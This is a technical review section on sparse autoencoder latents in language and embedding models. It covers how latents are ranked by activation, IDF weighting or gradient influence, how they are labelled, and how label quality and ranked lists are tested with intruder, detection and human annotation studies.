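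Guo and colleagues' larger experiment covers four models and 11 kinds of task, such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. They removed latents one at a time and compared the change in the answer's probability with two predictions, one from the gradient and one from a linear regression of the output on the latent's direction. In cases where the probability changed, the gradient correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 91 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The regression was correct 17 to 35 per cent of the time. This is worse than guessing, partly because the regression used only the last token. It therefore predicted no change for many latents that were active earlier in the text, and they counted those predictions as wrong.

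A more basic problem is that correlation doesn't show whether a latent affects the output. Guo and colleagues give the example of two internal values that are always equal, when the output depends only on the second. Both values predict the output perfectly across any number of texts, but changing the first has no effect. The class-based rankings have the same limitation, because a latent can accompany the prediction "sports" without contributing to it. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own rankings.

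The gradient is less reliable for choosing the single most influential latent and for predicting large changes. When Guo and colleagues steered a model by adding a latent's direction at its maximum observed strength, the latent with the largest gradient score had the largest effect in 16 of 28 comparisons. The regression's top latent had the largest effect in one comparison, and the statistical method's top latent did in three. At five times that strength, the gradient's estimate was off by more than half for most latents.

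Even when it is accurate, ranking latents by their influence on the next token tends to favour those close to the output, which may have little to do with what the passage is about. The most influential latent in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* promotes the letter "k" as the next token, and its total effect was 12 times that of the runner-up. Latents whose directions lined up with particular output tokens generally had larger effects, with a correlation of 0.375 in one set of SAEs.

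*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each latent two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens the latent's direction points to match the texts that activate it. The output score measures how well those tokens match the latent's effect on what the model writes. Latents with high output scores worked much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

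Averaging different kinds of salience hides such disagreements. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can find the latents for a given concept, scores each latent out of 100 on three measures and takes the mean: its rank by activation, how well it separates texts about the concept from other texts, and how much it steers the model toward the concept. A latent that scores 100 on the first two measures and 0 on steering gets 67, the same as one that scores 67 on all three, although the first would be a good choice for describing a text and useless for changing the model's output.

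If latents are ranked by influence, their labels should also describe what they do to the output. People usually label a latent from the texts that activate it, which explains why it is active but not what effect it has. *From Input to Output* (2026) examines this mismatch at different depths of a model and finds that, in the middle layers, neither the activating texts nor the tokens a latent's direction points to reliably describe its effect. The paper's method instead amplifies the latent and records which tokens become more or less likely. Without labels that describe effects, a list ranked by influence could put the right latent first and still mislead the reader about what it contributed.

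## How do latents get their labels, and how far can the labels be trusted?

Training gives a latent a number, such as 8983, but no name. Because an SAE has tens of thousands of latents, researchers usually use a language model to label them. The model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a short description of what the texts have in common.

Park and colleagues labelled every latent in their *k* = 32 SAE that is active on at least one MS MARCO passage. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI, the 30 passages that activate it most strongly, with the activation printed after each one. They asked the model to describe the common pattern in one to eight words, without listing several possible interpretations, dwelling on particular tokens or mentioning uninformative examples. The resulting labels are quick to read, but they don't show uncertainty. If half the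 passages concern beards and the other half have nothing in common, the reader will probably see a label about beards, with no warning that it fits only half the passages.

Jiang and colleagues instead pick examples at random to label the latents of their token-level SAE. A language model gets ten phrases that activate the latent and ten that don't, and writes a label for what the activating phrases share. The non-activating phrases help rule out labels that would fit almost any text, but they are less useful for ruling out labels that are only somewhat too broad. For a latent about prices in the 1960s, ten random non-activating phrases are unlikely to include any about prices in other decades, so the model may label the latent "prices".

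Jiang and colleagues mostly reused existing labels, which they found for 61,521 of the 65,536 latents. They suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE, had removed many latents for harmful content. If so, a list for a text about violence could lack its most relevant entry. They didn't fully trust the existing labels, so they relabelled the top 200 latents before comparing the answers of different chatbots. Someone describing a single text could do the same for the top ten or twenty with little work.

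### What the strongest examples leave out

The average latent in the SAE of Park and colleagues is active on about 11,500 passages, but its label is based on only 30 of them, or about one in 380, all from the top of its activation range. The definitions latent is active on at least 8.83 million passages, so its label is based on about one in 300,000. That label may describe the 30 passages well without explaining why the latent has an activation of 4.94 on a passage about prices in the 1960s.

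Labels are least reliable for weak activations. For example, the list for the sunburn and typhoid links includes a label for the town of Reston, probably because the word "Restylane" activated the latent. If the latent responds strongly to the town and weakly to other words that begin the same way, the 30 strongest passages will all be about the town, and so will the label. From another label in the same list, "Descriptive definitions of -oid terms and legal/medical contexts", readers can at least tell that spelling is involved, in this case the end of "typhoid".

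The query "how is the weather in jamaica" is a similar example. Its strongest latents concern tropical climates and monthly weather, but a latent labeled "Step-by-step functional mechanism explanations" appears further down, with a weighted score of 1.40. The query isn't about a mechanism. The latent probably responds to the word "how", and the passages that activate it most strongly explain how something works.

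Random examples are more likely than the strongest ones to reveal a second meaning. Suppose 30 per cent of a latent's activations, all of them weak, have a different meaning from the rest. The 30 strongest passages will include none of these, whereas ten random examples will miss them only 3 per cent of the time, or 35 per cent if the share is 10 per cent. But when most of a latent's activations are weak and noisy, a random sample will be mostly noise too.

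Another option is to shorten the examples. The survey by Shu and colleagues describes a method that removes tokens from each strongly activating text as long as the text keeps at least half its activation. This finds more of the relevant examples but is less precise, and it can remove the meaning. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a latent whose strongest phrases included "Prior to Chomsky's work" and "Before the GPS". A language model summarised these phrases as references to related work, but the shortened versions pointed only to the words "before" and "prior to".

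Wu and colleagues argue that a latent's strongest examples tend to share wording rather than a subject, because SAE training treats each token separately and a text of 100 words has one subject but about 100 local patterns of wording. They call this frequency bias. For one of their latents, the five strongest phrases all contained the instruction "Provide step".

### Labels from the vocabulary

Wu and colleagues avoid example texts altogether by comparing the latent with individual words. Their method builds on vocabulary projection. A language model has an output vector *e_w* for every word or token *w* that it can produce, and it scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that vector with its own final internal vector. The same calculation with a latent's direction *d_i* gives

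$$\ell_i(w) = e_w \cdot d_i$$

A latent's label is either its highest-scoring words or a language model's summary of them. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) list the top ten words for a latent from Gemma 2 9B, including "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". Another latent's top words include "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", so that latent may concern spelling.

Many latents don't produce such a clear list. Liu and Deng call a latent "semantic" if its top ten words are similar in spelling, if the model represents those words similarly, and if the latent's scores are concentrated on a few words. On average across layers, 24 per cent of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in Gemma 2 9B met all three criteria.

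These percentages depend on where Liu and Deng set the three cut-offs. They chose each one so that half the latents would pass it at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, which means that at most 50 per cent could pass all three at that layer. But the cut-offs seem reasonable, because a language model that judged the word lists without being shown the results agreed closely with the classification (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A latent that fails might still represent something meaningful, such as a broad topic or a style of writing, that no small group of words expresses.

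The pass rate also depended on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers passed, compared with more than half at the final layer. Liu and Deng also compared each latent's encoder pattern with the vectors the model uses for its input tokens. This comparison worked well in the early layers but hardly at all after the first third of the model. Early latents mostly recognise words already in the text, while late ones promote words that may come next. A label based on output words can therefore correctly describe what a late latent does without describing the text.

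Vocabulary projection also requires a model that predicts words. An embedding model such as SimLM outputs a vector for the whole text, so there may be no suitable word vectors to compare its latents with.

### Correcting for frequent words

Shu and colleagues warn in their survey that frequent words can dominate the projection because their output vectors are often long. A dot product depends on length as well as direction. For example, if a latent direction has length 1, a frequent word with a vector of length 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.2 to that direction scores 0.6. A rarer word with a vector of length 1 and a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.5, even though its vector is closer to the latent's direction.

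Wu and colleagues correct for this by also asking how specific each word is to the latent. They look for a set *S* of *M* words that shares the most information with the latent, and arrive at

$$\arg\max_{|S| = M} \sum_{w \in S} p(w \mid i)\,\log p(i \mid w)$$

with the probabilities

$$p(w \mid i) = \frac{e^{\,e_w \cdot d_i}}{\sum_{v} e^{\,e_v \cdot d_i}}, \qquad p(i \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,e_w \cdot d_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,e_w \cdot d_j}}$$

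Both fractions have the same numerator, but the first divides by the total over all words *v* and the second by the total over all latents *j*. The second division penalises words that match every latent. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, suppose "the" has a dot product of 3 with every latent, while "glacier" has 2.5 with one latent and 0 with the others. Vocabulary projection would rank "the" above "glacier" for that latent. But *p(i | w)* is 0.001 for "the" and 0.012 for "glacier", so "glacier" is 12 times as specific.

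The correction resembles IDF, except that it counts how many latents a word matches instead of how many texts activate a latent. Wu and colleagues note that the word-count version of IDF weighting can be derived from the same mutual-information objective, but that the derivation makes assumptions that don't hold here about how words are distributed over documents.

Taken literally, the printed formula can rank an irrelevant word above a relevant one. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a tiny *p(w | i)* raises a word's contribution by bringing it close to zero. A relevant word with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.012 contributes −0.044, while an unrelated one with 0.00001 and 0.0001 contributes −0.00009, which is higher. Some of the word lists that Wu and colleagues print have a clear theme, such as time or software, so their code presumably doesn't apply the formula literally.

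They tested the method on an SAE with 65,536 latents at layer 8 of Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model. For each latent, they chose ten words and had a GPT-4o model summarise them. In a separate conversation, the model rated on a four-level scale how well the words fit the summary, and the top two levels counted as a success. For comparison, they repeated this with the five strongest phrases from a validation set of 12 million tokens, both whole and shortened.

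| Source of the label | Success, latents active on the validation set | Success, all latents |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest phrases | 59.16% | 23.17% |
| Shortened phrases | 38.79% | 15.13% |
| Words chosen by mutual information | 67.39% | 66.98% |

The large gap in the last column is mostly because only about 39 per cent of the latents (one column divided by the other) were active on the validation set. The rest had no phrases to summarise. More text would provide examples for more of them, but Wu and colleagues object to using the training texts because, they argue, SAEs tend to overfit them.

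The gap of 8 percentage points among active latents is a fairer comparison, but the judging was lenient. One latent's words were "commonly; impact; cater; widely; normally; gallery; judge; pros; independent; accurately". The model summarised them as "Art evaluation and critique" and gave this summary the highest rating, although only "gallery" and "judge" clearly support it. The test also did not measure whether texts about art criticism activate the latent.

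### Learning a word distribution for each latent

Words can also come from the texts in a collection instead of the model's vocabulary. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, treat each latent as a small topic, meaning a probability distribution over words. They store these distributions in a word-emission matrix *B*, with one row per latent and one column per word. To learn it, they keep the SAE fixed and adjust *B* until the active latents predict the words in each document *D* as well as possible:

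$$P(D) = \prod_{w \in D} \left[\pi P_0(w) + (1 - \pi) \sum_i B_{i,w}\,\theta_i \right]$$

Here θ*_i* is the latent's activation divided by the sum of all activations on the document. *P₀(w)* is a background probability for words that are common everywhere, and π, set to 0.3, is the share of words that the background accounts for. If documents with a high θ*_i* often contain "glacier", fitting the matrix raises the probability of "glacier" in row *i*.

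The background is meant to account for common words so that the latents don't have to, but it can't do this alone. Suppose "the" makes up 5 per cent of every document and has a background probability of 5 per cent. The background then supplies only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points, and the latents must supply the other 3.5.

Girrbach and Akata therefore also weight each word's contribution to the training objective by its IDF, divided by the highest IDF of any word:

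$$\frac{\log(N / \mathrm{df}(w))}{\max_v \log(N / \mathrm{df}(v))}$$

Document frequency here refers to words, not latents. Suppose the rarest word in a collection of 10,000 documents appears in only one. A word that appears in ten documents then gets a weight of 0.75, a word in half the collection gets 0.075, and a word in every document gets zero. A word's rarity therefore affects the labels themselves, whereas IDF weighting of a ranked list affects only their order.

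A row of the matrix draws on every document that activates the latent, weighted by how strongly each one does, whereas a label from the 30 strongest passages leaves out the rest. The row also describes the latent in the collection being studied, which may not be the one the SAE was trained on. But the reader gets a list of words instead of a phrase, and a latent for a formal tone may be hard to recognise from its words. A latent that is active in every document, with about the same θ*_i each time, would probably also get an uninformative row, because its activations don't help predict which words a document contains.

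### Duplicate and over-broad labels

Even a label that fits its latent can make a ranking harder to read. One of the passages that Park and colleagues print gives average April temperatures in Montego Bay, Jamaica. These are the six highest entries in its IDF-weighted list:

| Label | Weighted score |
|---|---|
| April average weather statistics and descriptions | 8.61 |
| Location-focused demographic and geographic summaries | 5.36 |
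| Geographic location demographic and statistical summaries | 5.27 |
| Structured factual data on locations and services | 4.41 |
| Detailed March weather summaries with temperature and sunshine data | 3.73 |
| Year-round tropical warm humid climate | 3.65 |

The second, third and fourth labels mean nearly the same thing, and all three are too broad for this text, which contains no population figures or descriptions of services. Someone who read only the top four entries would learn that the passage is about April weather somewhere, but not that the place is tropical. Keeping only the highest-ranked of the three would bring the tropical climate into the top four.

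Girrbach and Akata's clustering method could remove such repetition more systematically, though they use it to obtain topics of a useful size. They represent each latent by the weighted sum of its words' vectors, using only the most probable words that together make up 90 per cent of its distribution, and then cluster the latents into a chosen number of topics. If a ranking uses these clusters, document frequency should be counted again for each cluster, since a concept split among several latents looks rarer than it is.

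Merging latents only because their labels match is riskier. In the failed pathogen search, the query and the wrong passage share the definitions label. If that label belongs to two different latents, a reader comparing the lists would count a shared concept, but a search index that uses latents as terms would not. Comparing the latents' directions, or the passages that activate them, would show whether the difference is meaningful. To write labels that distinguish the two, the labelling model would need texts that activate one and not the other, which are rarely found among random non-activating examples.

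The opposite error occurs when latents for the same thing have different labels. Jiang and colleagues searched for surprising correlations by finding pairs of latents that often occur together but have labels with dissimilar meanings. A bad label can make an obvious pair look surprising, so they relabelled both latents in each pair separately and had a language model check how often the two concepts really occurred together.

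Labels can also be broader than the latent. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) compares labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE latents, with labels it generates directly from each latent's decoder direction. Neuronpedia labels one latent "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the token with the highest activation is consistently "forever", which is also the new label. This is one of a few selected cases, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

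An over-broad label is still true of the text, but it is less specific than the latent's rank implies. The latent for financial and social benchmarks of 1960 is active on 0.16 per cent of passages, which gives it an IDF weight of 6.4. If its label were "money and prices", which fits 3 per cent of passages, the entry would still be at the top of the list, even though a latent that common would have a weight of only 3.5. Some labels leave out the essential detail. One in the sunburn list is "Ambiguous term referencing band, contracts, and medical contexts", which doesn't include the term itself.

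Weighting can't correct any of this, since it only moves a misleading label up or down the list.

### Detection and fuzzing

Researchers usually check a label by asking a language model to predict, from the label alone, where the latent is active. In a test called detection, the model reads the label and several short texts, then answers 1 for each text that fits the label and 0 for each that doesn't. A good label lets the model pick out the texts that activate the latent.

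Fuzzing tests the label on individual tokens. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) marks some tokens in each text and asks a model whether every marked token fits the label, showing it five texts at a time in shuffled order. In one example, the label concerns the tight end, a position in American football. One text is correctly marked at "tight end". Another, a sentence about football coaches, is incorrectly marked at "about" and "men". Detection might accept both texts because both are about football positions, but fuzzing should reject the second.

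*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports both scores as an AUC, the probability that the scoring model rates a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the share of positives accepted and the share of negatives rejected. If the model accepts 40 of 50 activating texts and wrongly accepts 5 of 50 others, the score is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. In the same study's simulation test, the model predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for each text. This test is more relevant to ranking, which depends on how strongly a latent activates as well as whether it does.

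Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* finds that pipeline choices account for most of the variance in scores. One such choice is which activating texts to use, which can change a label's score. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses 50 activating and 50 random texts of 32 tokens each, and draws the activating ones from ten bands of activation strength. Suppose a label fits only the stronger half of a latent's activations, and the scoring model applies the label without mistakes. The model would then accept half the activating texts and reject all the random ones, for a score of 0.75. If all the activating texts came from the top band, the same label would score 1.

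Random negatives also fail to expose an over-broad label, because most are easy to reject. If "money and prices" fits 3 per cent of passages, including all those that activate the benchmarks latent, detection would wrongly accept about 1.5 of 50 random passages and give a score of about 0.985. Yet only about 5 per cent of the passages that fit the label (14,300 of roughly 265,000) activate the latent. Negatives about prices in other decades would reveal the problem. Fuzzing probably wouldn't help with "eternal states" either, because the marked word "forever" fits that label.

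Fuzzing needs activations on individual tokens, which an embedding SAE doesn't have. Detection can still be used, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) adapts it to SAEs that give each latent one activation for a whole 128-token text. The labelling model must describe a general pattern, such as topic, style or intent, in at most 30 words and without looking for a trigger word. The scoring model then gets the label and eight complete texts, and selects those that should activate the latent. The average score includes all 1,000 sampled latents, even those whose labels match no activating text, so bad labels aren't excluded.

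Park and colleagues report no detection scores for their labels. Their intrusion test checks whether the passages that most strongly activate a latent belong together, without using the label. A latent could pass it and still have the wrong label for the weaker activations further down a list.

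## How is the interpretability of a ranking tested?

A ranked list can fail because its entries are meaningless or because the wrong entries are at the top. Most published tests cover only the first problem, by checking whether the texts that activate a single latent have something in common. To test the order, researchers also need to show readers whole lists.

### Finding the intruder

The usual test of a single latent comes from work on topic models, an older method that describes a collection of texts by topics. Each topic is a probability distribution over words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed people six words. Five were the most probable words in one topic, and the sixth was an intruder. Most people can find the intruder among dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but if the topic's five words have nothing in common, people have to guess. Each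 intruder was improbable in the tested topic but probable in another, so people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. A topic's score was the share of its eight judges who found the intruder.

Chang and colleagues found that topic models that predicted new text better often had topics that people found harder to interpret. Good results on another task, such as search, are therefore weak evidence that people can interpret a model's output. *SPINE* (2017) later applied Chang and colleagues' test to sparse word embeddings, using 300 of the 1,000 dimensions in each embedding.

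Park and colleagues replaced the words with passages. For each latent, they took the nine passages that activate it most strongly, added one random passage that doesn't activate it, and asked GPT-4.1 mini to find the intruder. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. If the model recognises the intruder for a share *s* of the latents and guesses for the rest, its accuracy *a* is *s* + (1 − *s*)/10, so

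$$s = \frac{a - 0.1}{0.9}$$

The last column of the table gives this share.

| Units tested | Accuracy | Share after allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, *k* = 32 | 0.859 | 84% |
| SAE latents, *k* = 48 | 0.829 | 81% |
| SAE latents, *k* = 64 | 0.808 | 79% |
| SAE latents, *k* = 128 | 0.764 | 74% |
| The 768 dimensions of SimLM's embedding | 0.46 | 40% |

The latents are much more coherent than the embedding's own dimensions, even at *k* = 128. Park and colleagues don't report how many latents they tested, so the sampling error is unknown. If they tested 500 latents per SAE, for example, the gap between *k* = 32 and *k* = 48 would be only 1.3 standard errors, and the gap between *k* = 32 and *k* = 128 would be 3.9. The comparison with the embedding's dimensions is also slightly unclear. Those dimensions are almost never exactly zero, so choosing a passage that "doesn't activate"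 one of them requires another rule, which the paper doesn't give.

Random intruders are usually as easy to reject as the random negatives in label tests. If a latent's nine strongest passages are all about the weather, GPT-4.1 mini will probably find the intruder whether the latent responds to April, to warm climates or to weather in general.

The average accuracy also counts every latent once, even though common latents appear in many more lists than rare ones. Suppose 1 per cent of the latents fill half of a typical list and have an average accuracy of 0.4. The other latents would need an average accuracy of 0.864 to give the reported average of 0.859, but the average accuracy over the entries in that list would be only 0.63.

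Some evidence from a protein model suggests that common latents are harder to interpret. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied an intruder test to a model that predicts protein structures. In an early comparison, almost none of the latents in a high-frequency band were clearly interpretable. The main test sampled 50 latents from each of three frequency bands. Sampling a text SAE's latents by frequency band, including the most common ones, would show whether those are harder to interpret, as Park and colleagues believe.

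### Weaker activations

The nine passages in the test by Park and colleagues all come from the top of a latent's activation range, but a list also contains latents that the text activates only weakly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested the whole range, using token-level SAEs at four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. Each question had four texts that activate the latent and one "intruder" that doesn't, all 32 tokens long. When the latent's activations were ordered by strength, the four activating texts all came from the same tenth. Paulo and Belrose marked the activating tokens in these texts, and marked random tokens in the intruder so that the marks wouldn't reveal which text it was.

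The researchers answered the questions themselves for 56 latents and were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was over 80 per cent for a third of the latents and under 30 per cent for one in seven. It averaged 78 per cent on the strongest activations and fell on weaker ones, but stayed well above chance. For the clearest latents, it was above 75 per cent even on the weakest activations. An entry based on a weak activation can therefore be meaningful, but testing only the passages with the strongest activations probably overstates how clear such entries are.

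In another experiment, all five texts activated the latent, and the odd one out differed only in how strongly it did so. Llama 3.1 70B found a text from the weakest tenth among four from the strongest tenth in 51 per cent of trials. If latents only detected whether a concept was present, the result should have been close to chance, or 20 per cent. Texts that activate a latent strongly must therefore often differ visibly from those that activate it weakly. In the reverse task, the model found a strong text among weak ones in only about 13 per cent of trials, perhaps because the strong text looked like the clearest example of whatever the others had in common.

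Paulo and Belrose also provide some support for using a language model as the judge. Across latents, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, close to the 0.87 between two people who judged a smaller set of 40 latents. In *C2R* (2026), people and GPT-5-mini predicted activations from labels and gave the same answer 97.3 per cent of the time. The choice of judge still matters, since Llama 3.1 8B found only 27 per cent of the intruders. Neither study tested GPT-4.1 mini.

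Human intruder scores, which rate the latents themselves, correlated only loosely (0.50) with detection scores, which rate the latents' labels.

### Identifying a passage from its list

Park and colleagues ran two tests in which people read lists. In the first, an annotator saw a list of labels and IDF-weighted scores for one passage and had to pick that passage out of ten, the other nine chosen at random from MS MARCO. Six machine learning graduate students, none of whom wrote the paper, did this for 600 passages. Their accuracy was 0.943, or about 566 correct answers, compared with 60 expected from guessing.

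If the 600 answers are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.943 \times 0.057}{600}} \approx 0.0095$$

and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.96. However, answers from the same annotator aren't fully independent. If the annotators' underlying accuracies varied with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the margin would be about 3 points on either side instead of 2. In either case, the lists clearly contain enough information to identify the passage.

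The task doesn't require much information. The latent for financial and social benchmarks of 1960 is active on about 0.16 per cent of passages, so the chance that none of nine random distractors activates it is 0.9984⁹, or 98.6 per cent. One accurate label for a latent this rare is therefore usually enough to identify the right passage, even if the other entries in the ranking are vague or wrong.

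For example, the annotation sheet that Park and colleagues print contains the list with the forehead and llama latents. The distractors cover topics such as volcanoes, the side effects of a cholesterol drug, pizza calories and the city of San Jose. Only one passage mentions a forehead, so an annotator could answer correctly after reading the first entry, even with the llama latents in the list.

The IDF weighting may hardly have affected the result either. Multiplying activations by positive weights changes the order and scores of the latents but doesn't add or remove any. The printed list goes down to a score of 0.00, so the annotators apparently saw all of it. An unweighted list would have contained the same labels, so a patient reader could have found the forehead entry wherever it appeared.

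Park and colleagues showed annotators only lists weighted by IDF, so the result can't show that weighting made the lists easier to read. Their only direct evidence for that is one example, the passage about the 1960s.

### Predicting which passage ranks higher

In the second test, annotators saw a query, two passages and the weighted lists for all three, and predicted which passage SimLM had ranked higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Park and colleagues counted a passage as retrieved if SimLM placed it among the first thousand results. They sampled 200 pairs of each of three kinds, half from each of two query sets, for a total of 600.

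| Pair | Accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two relevant passages, both retrieved | 0.903 | 0.86–0.94 |
| A relevant passage that was retrieved and one that wasn't | 0.938 | 0.90–0.97 |
| An irrelevant passage that was retrieved and a relevant one that wasn't | 0.921 | 0.88–0.96 |

The intervals in the last column assume 200 independent answers per row. That may not be quite right, because none of the accuracies corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 200 (0.903 would be 180.6). Perhaps Park and colleagues averaged over annotators who judged different numbers of pairs. If each row does have 200 answers, the largest difference between rows is 1.3 standard errors, which is not good evidence that one kind of pair was easier than another.

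Annotators could also read the passages, which makes the first two rows hard to interpret. An annotator who chose the passage that seemed to answer the query better might have done well without looking at the lists. Park and colleagues report no results for annotators who saw only the texts.

The third row is stronger evidence because SimLM ranked the irrelevant passage higher in each of these pairs, so annotators who chose the better answer would usually have been wrong. They must have learned something about SimLM from the lists, unless they noticed some other pattern in its mistakes.

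However, the annotators may not have needed the labels. The sheets show all the scores and highlight the latents that a passage shares with the query. For the query about the weather in Jamaica, the latent for tropical climates scores 13.24 on the query, 3.65 on a passage about April and 9.29 on a passage about October. Multiplying the query's score by each passage's score gives 48 for April and 123 for October. The October passage also has two other highlighted latents, which add about 7. An annotator could therefore predict that the October passage ranks higher without knowing what any of the latents mean. Giving some annotators the sheets without the labels would show how much the labels help.

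Raw activations might even work better for this task, because SimLM's match score doesn't use IDF. If the SAE reconstructs both embeddings well and its latents point in nearly perpendicular directions, the match between query *q* and passage *p* is roughly

$$\hat{q} \cdot \hat{p} \approx \sum_i z_{q,i}\,z_{p,i}$$

Someone who multiplies the weighted scores instead gets

$$\sum_i w_i^2\,z_{q,i}\,z_{p,i}$$

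This gives a latent with an IDF weight of 6 nine times as much influence, relative to its true contribution, as one with a weight of 2. The approximation is rough, since 24,576 directions can't all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions. But it shows why the weighting that helps someone recognise a passage's subject may misrepresent how SimLM matched the passage to a query.

### Other tests of whole lists

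Chang and colleagues also designed a test called topic intrusion, which is closer to a test of ranking. People saw a document's title and first few sentences along with four topics, each represented by eight words. Three were the document's highest-ranked topics, and the fourth was an intruder chosen at random from its low-ranked ones. If people can't find the intruder, the top three topics probably don't describe the document well.

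Topic intrusion would also work for latents. An unweighted list for the 1960s passage would put the definitions latent at the top, and readers might well mistake it for the intruder. But an entry can pass the test by being true of the text, even if it isn't informative. Readers would rarely reject a label such as "Informative and descriptive prose across topics", because it fits so many texts.

Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, built topic models from latents instead of words. Each topic consisted of several latents, and readers saw the labels of the most important ones. In their human study, 68 people each saw ten documents and ranked five descriptions of each one by how well they captured its meaning. Some descriptions came from latents and others from words. Zheng and colleagues converted the rankings into Elo scores, in which a lead of 100 points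 means that a method should win about 64 per cent of direct comparisons.

The study used Wikipedia articles and poems, and showed either the lists or one-sentence summaries. A method based on latents came first in three of the four cases. For summaries of poems, a word-based method came first, but its lead over one of the latent-based methods wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4.1 ranked the methods similarly, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.95, although each correlation is based on only eight methods.

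Zheng and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 to compare latent-based methods with their word-based counterparts on eight collections, and the latent-based methods did better in 42 of 48 comparisons. The main exception was on a collection of congressional bill summaries when GPT-4.1 saw the lists themselves. Zheng and colleagues think the labels were less specific than the keywords from the word-based models.

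This is good evidence that people can compare whole lists and that labels can describe a document better than keywords, but it doesn't test IDF. One of the three latent-based methods, a version of a topic model called BERTopic, does use a form of rarity weighting. If tf*_{c,i}* is the number of times latent *i* occurs in a cluster of documents *c*, tf*_i* is its total across clusters and *A* is the average total for a cluster, the method ranks latents by

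$$\mathrm{tf}_{c,i}\,\log\left(1 + \frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_i}\right)$$

The method with rarity weighting scored lower than the simplest latent-based method in 15 of 16 cases. The weighting may not be the reason, because the two methods also form topics differently. All three methods first removed latents for grammar and other matters unrelated to topics, so there was less for rarity weighting to correct.

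Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, provide some evidence about the order within a list. They trained SAEs on embeddings of medical texts, then gave a language model a latent's label and a text and had it predict the probability that the latent is active on that text. They compared these predictions with the latent's activation rank among the text's active latents, without showing the model the rank. The average predicted probability fell from the strongest group of latents to the weakest in every case, including on medical collections that the SAE hadn't trained on. So the labels of strongly activated latents tend to fit the text better than those of weakly activated ones, which supports using raw activation as at least part of the score.

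The same method could easily compare raw and IDF-weighted orders by sorting each text's latents both ways and checking how well the labels at the top of each list fit the text. But a broad label can fit a text without helping to describe it, so this comparison would favour common latents over more informative ones.

Bouchacourt and Brison also tested labels with five medical experts, who judged whether a latent would activate on a passage. Their average answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 74 to 97 per cent. The latents came from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so the result shows how clear the best labels can be and may not hold for a typical list. The experts' average predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual activity, while the language model's had a correlation of 0.44 on a wider selection of latents and texts from the same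 collection.

### Comparing raw and weighted lists

None of these studies shows people the same text's latents ranked both by raw activation and by IDF. A direct comparison would give readers short lists for the same passages, made with the same SAE and labels, and change only the ranking rule. Both lists should be cut to the same length, perhaps five entries, because the full lists differ only in order. The scores should be hidden, since readers are likely to notice a definitions latent marked 4.94 and ignore one marked 0.00. Each reader should see only one list per passage, so that seeing one doesn't help them with the other.

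The distractors should be about the same subject as the passage. The passage about the 1960s could appear with nine passages about American incomes and prices in other decades, and the passage about April in Montego Bay with passages about other months and other Caribbean towns. An ordinary word search could find candidates, and a person could check that only one passage fits. Choosing distractors by comparing latents would be worse, because similarity computed from weighted activations could produce distractors that are unusually hard for weighted lists.

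Harder distractors would also make a difference between the rules easier to detect. Suppose that, with random distractors, accuracy was 94.3 per cent for weighted lists and 92 per cent for raw lists. Detecting this difference with 80 per cent probability would take about 1,900 independent answers for each kind of list. If harder distractors reduced the accuracies to 80 and 70 per cent, about 290 answers for each kind would be enough. A language model could first try thousands of passages to find a suitable level of difficulty, though people would still have to do the final test.

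Identifying a passage from its list tests only whether the list is distinctive. A list with one very specific entry and four wrong ones could do well, so completeness needs a separate test. One group of people could read each passage without seeing its list and write down the main points. A second group could mark which points each list covers and which entries are false or too broad to be useful. For the 1960s passage, the points might be American incomes, the prices of particular goods, the decade and the effect of inflation. A list with three entries about the decade might be enough to identify the passage but would score poorly on this test.

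Faithfulness to the model needs a third test, much of which can be done without people. Bouchacourt and Brison calculate how much of a match score comes from the latents they show. In one of their examples, four latents account for 77 and 76 per cent of the scores of two passages about kidney stones. In another, about monitoring newborns who take a skin drug, four latents account for 53 per cent of the higher-ranked passage's score but only 35 per cent of the lower-ranked passage's, so the explanation leaves out most of what produced the lower score. The same calculation would show whether the top five latents in a raw or a weighted list account for more of the match.

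The result would depend on what the list is supposed to explain. A strong latent that is active everywhere can account for much of a passage's match score, but if its activation is the same on every passage, it adds the same amount to each score and can't change the order. Raw lists may therefore better explain a passage's score, while weighted lists may better explain why it ranked above another. To test this, one could remove each list's top five latents from every passage's embedding and measure how much the search results change.

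## Does rarity weighting improve search and matching?

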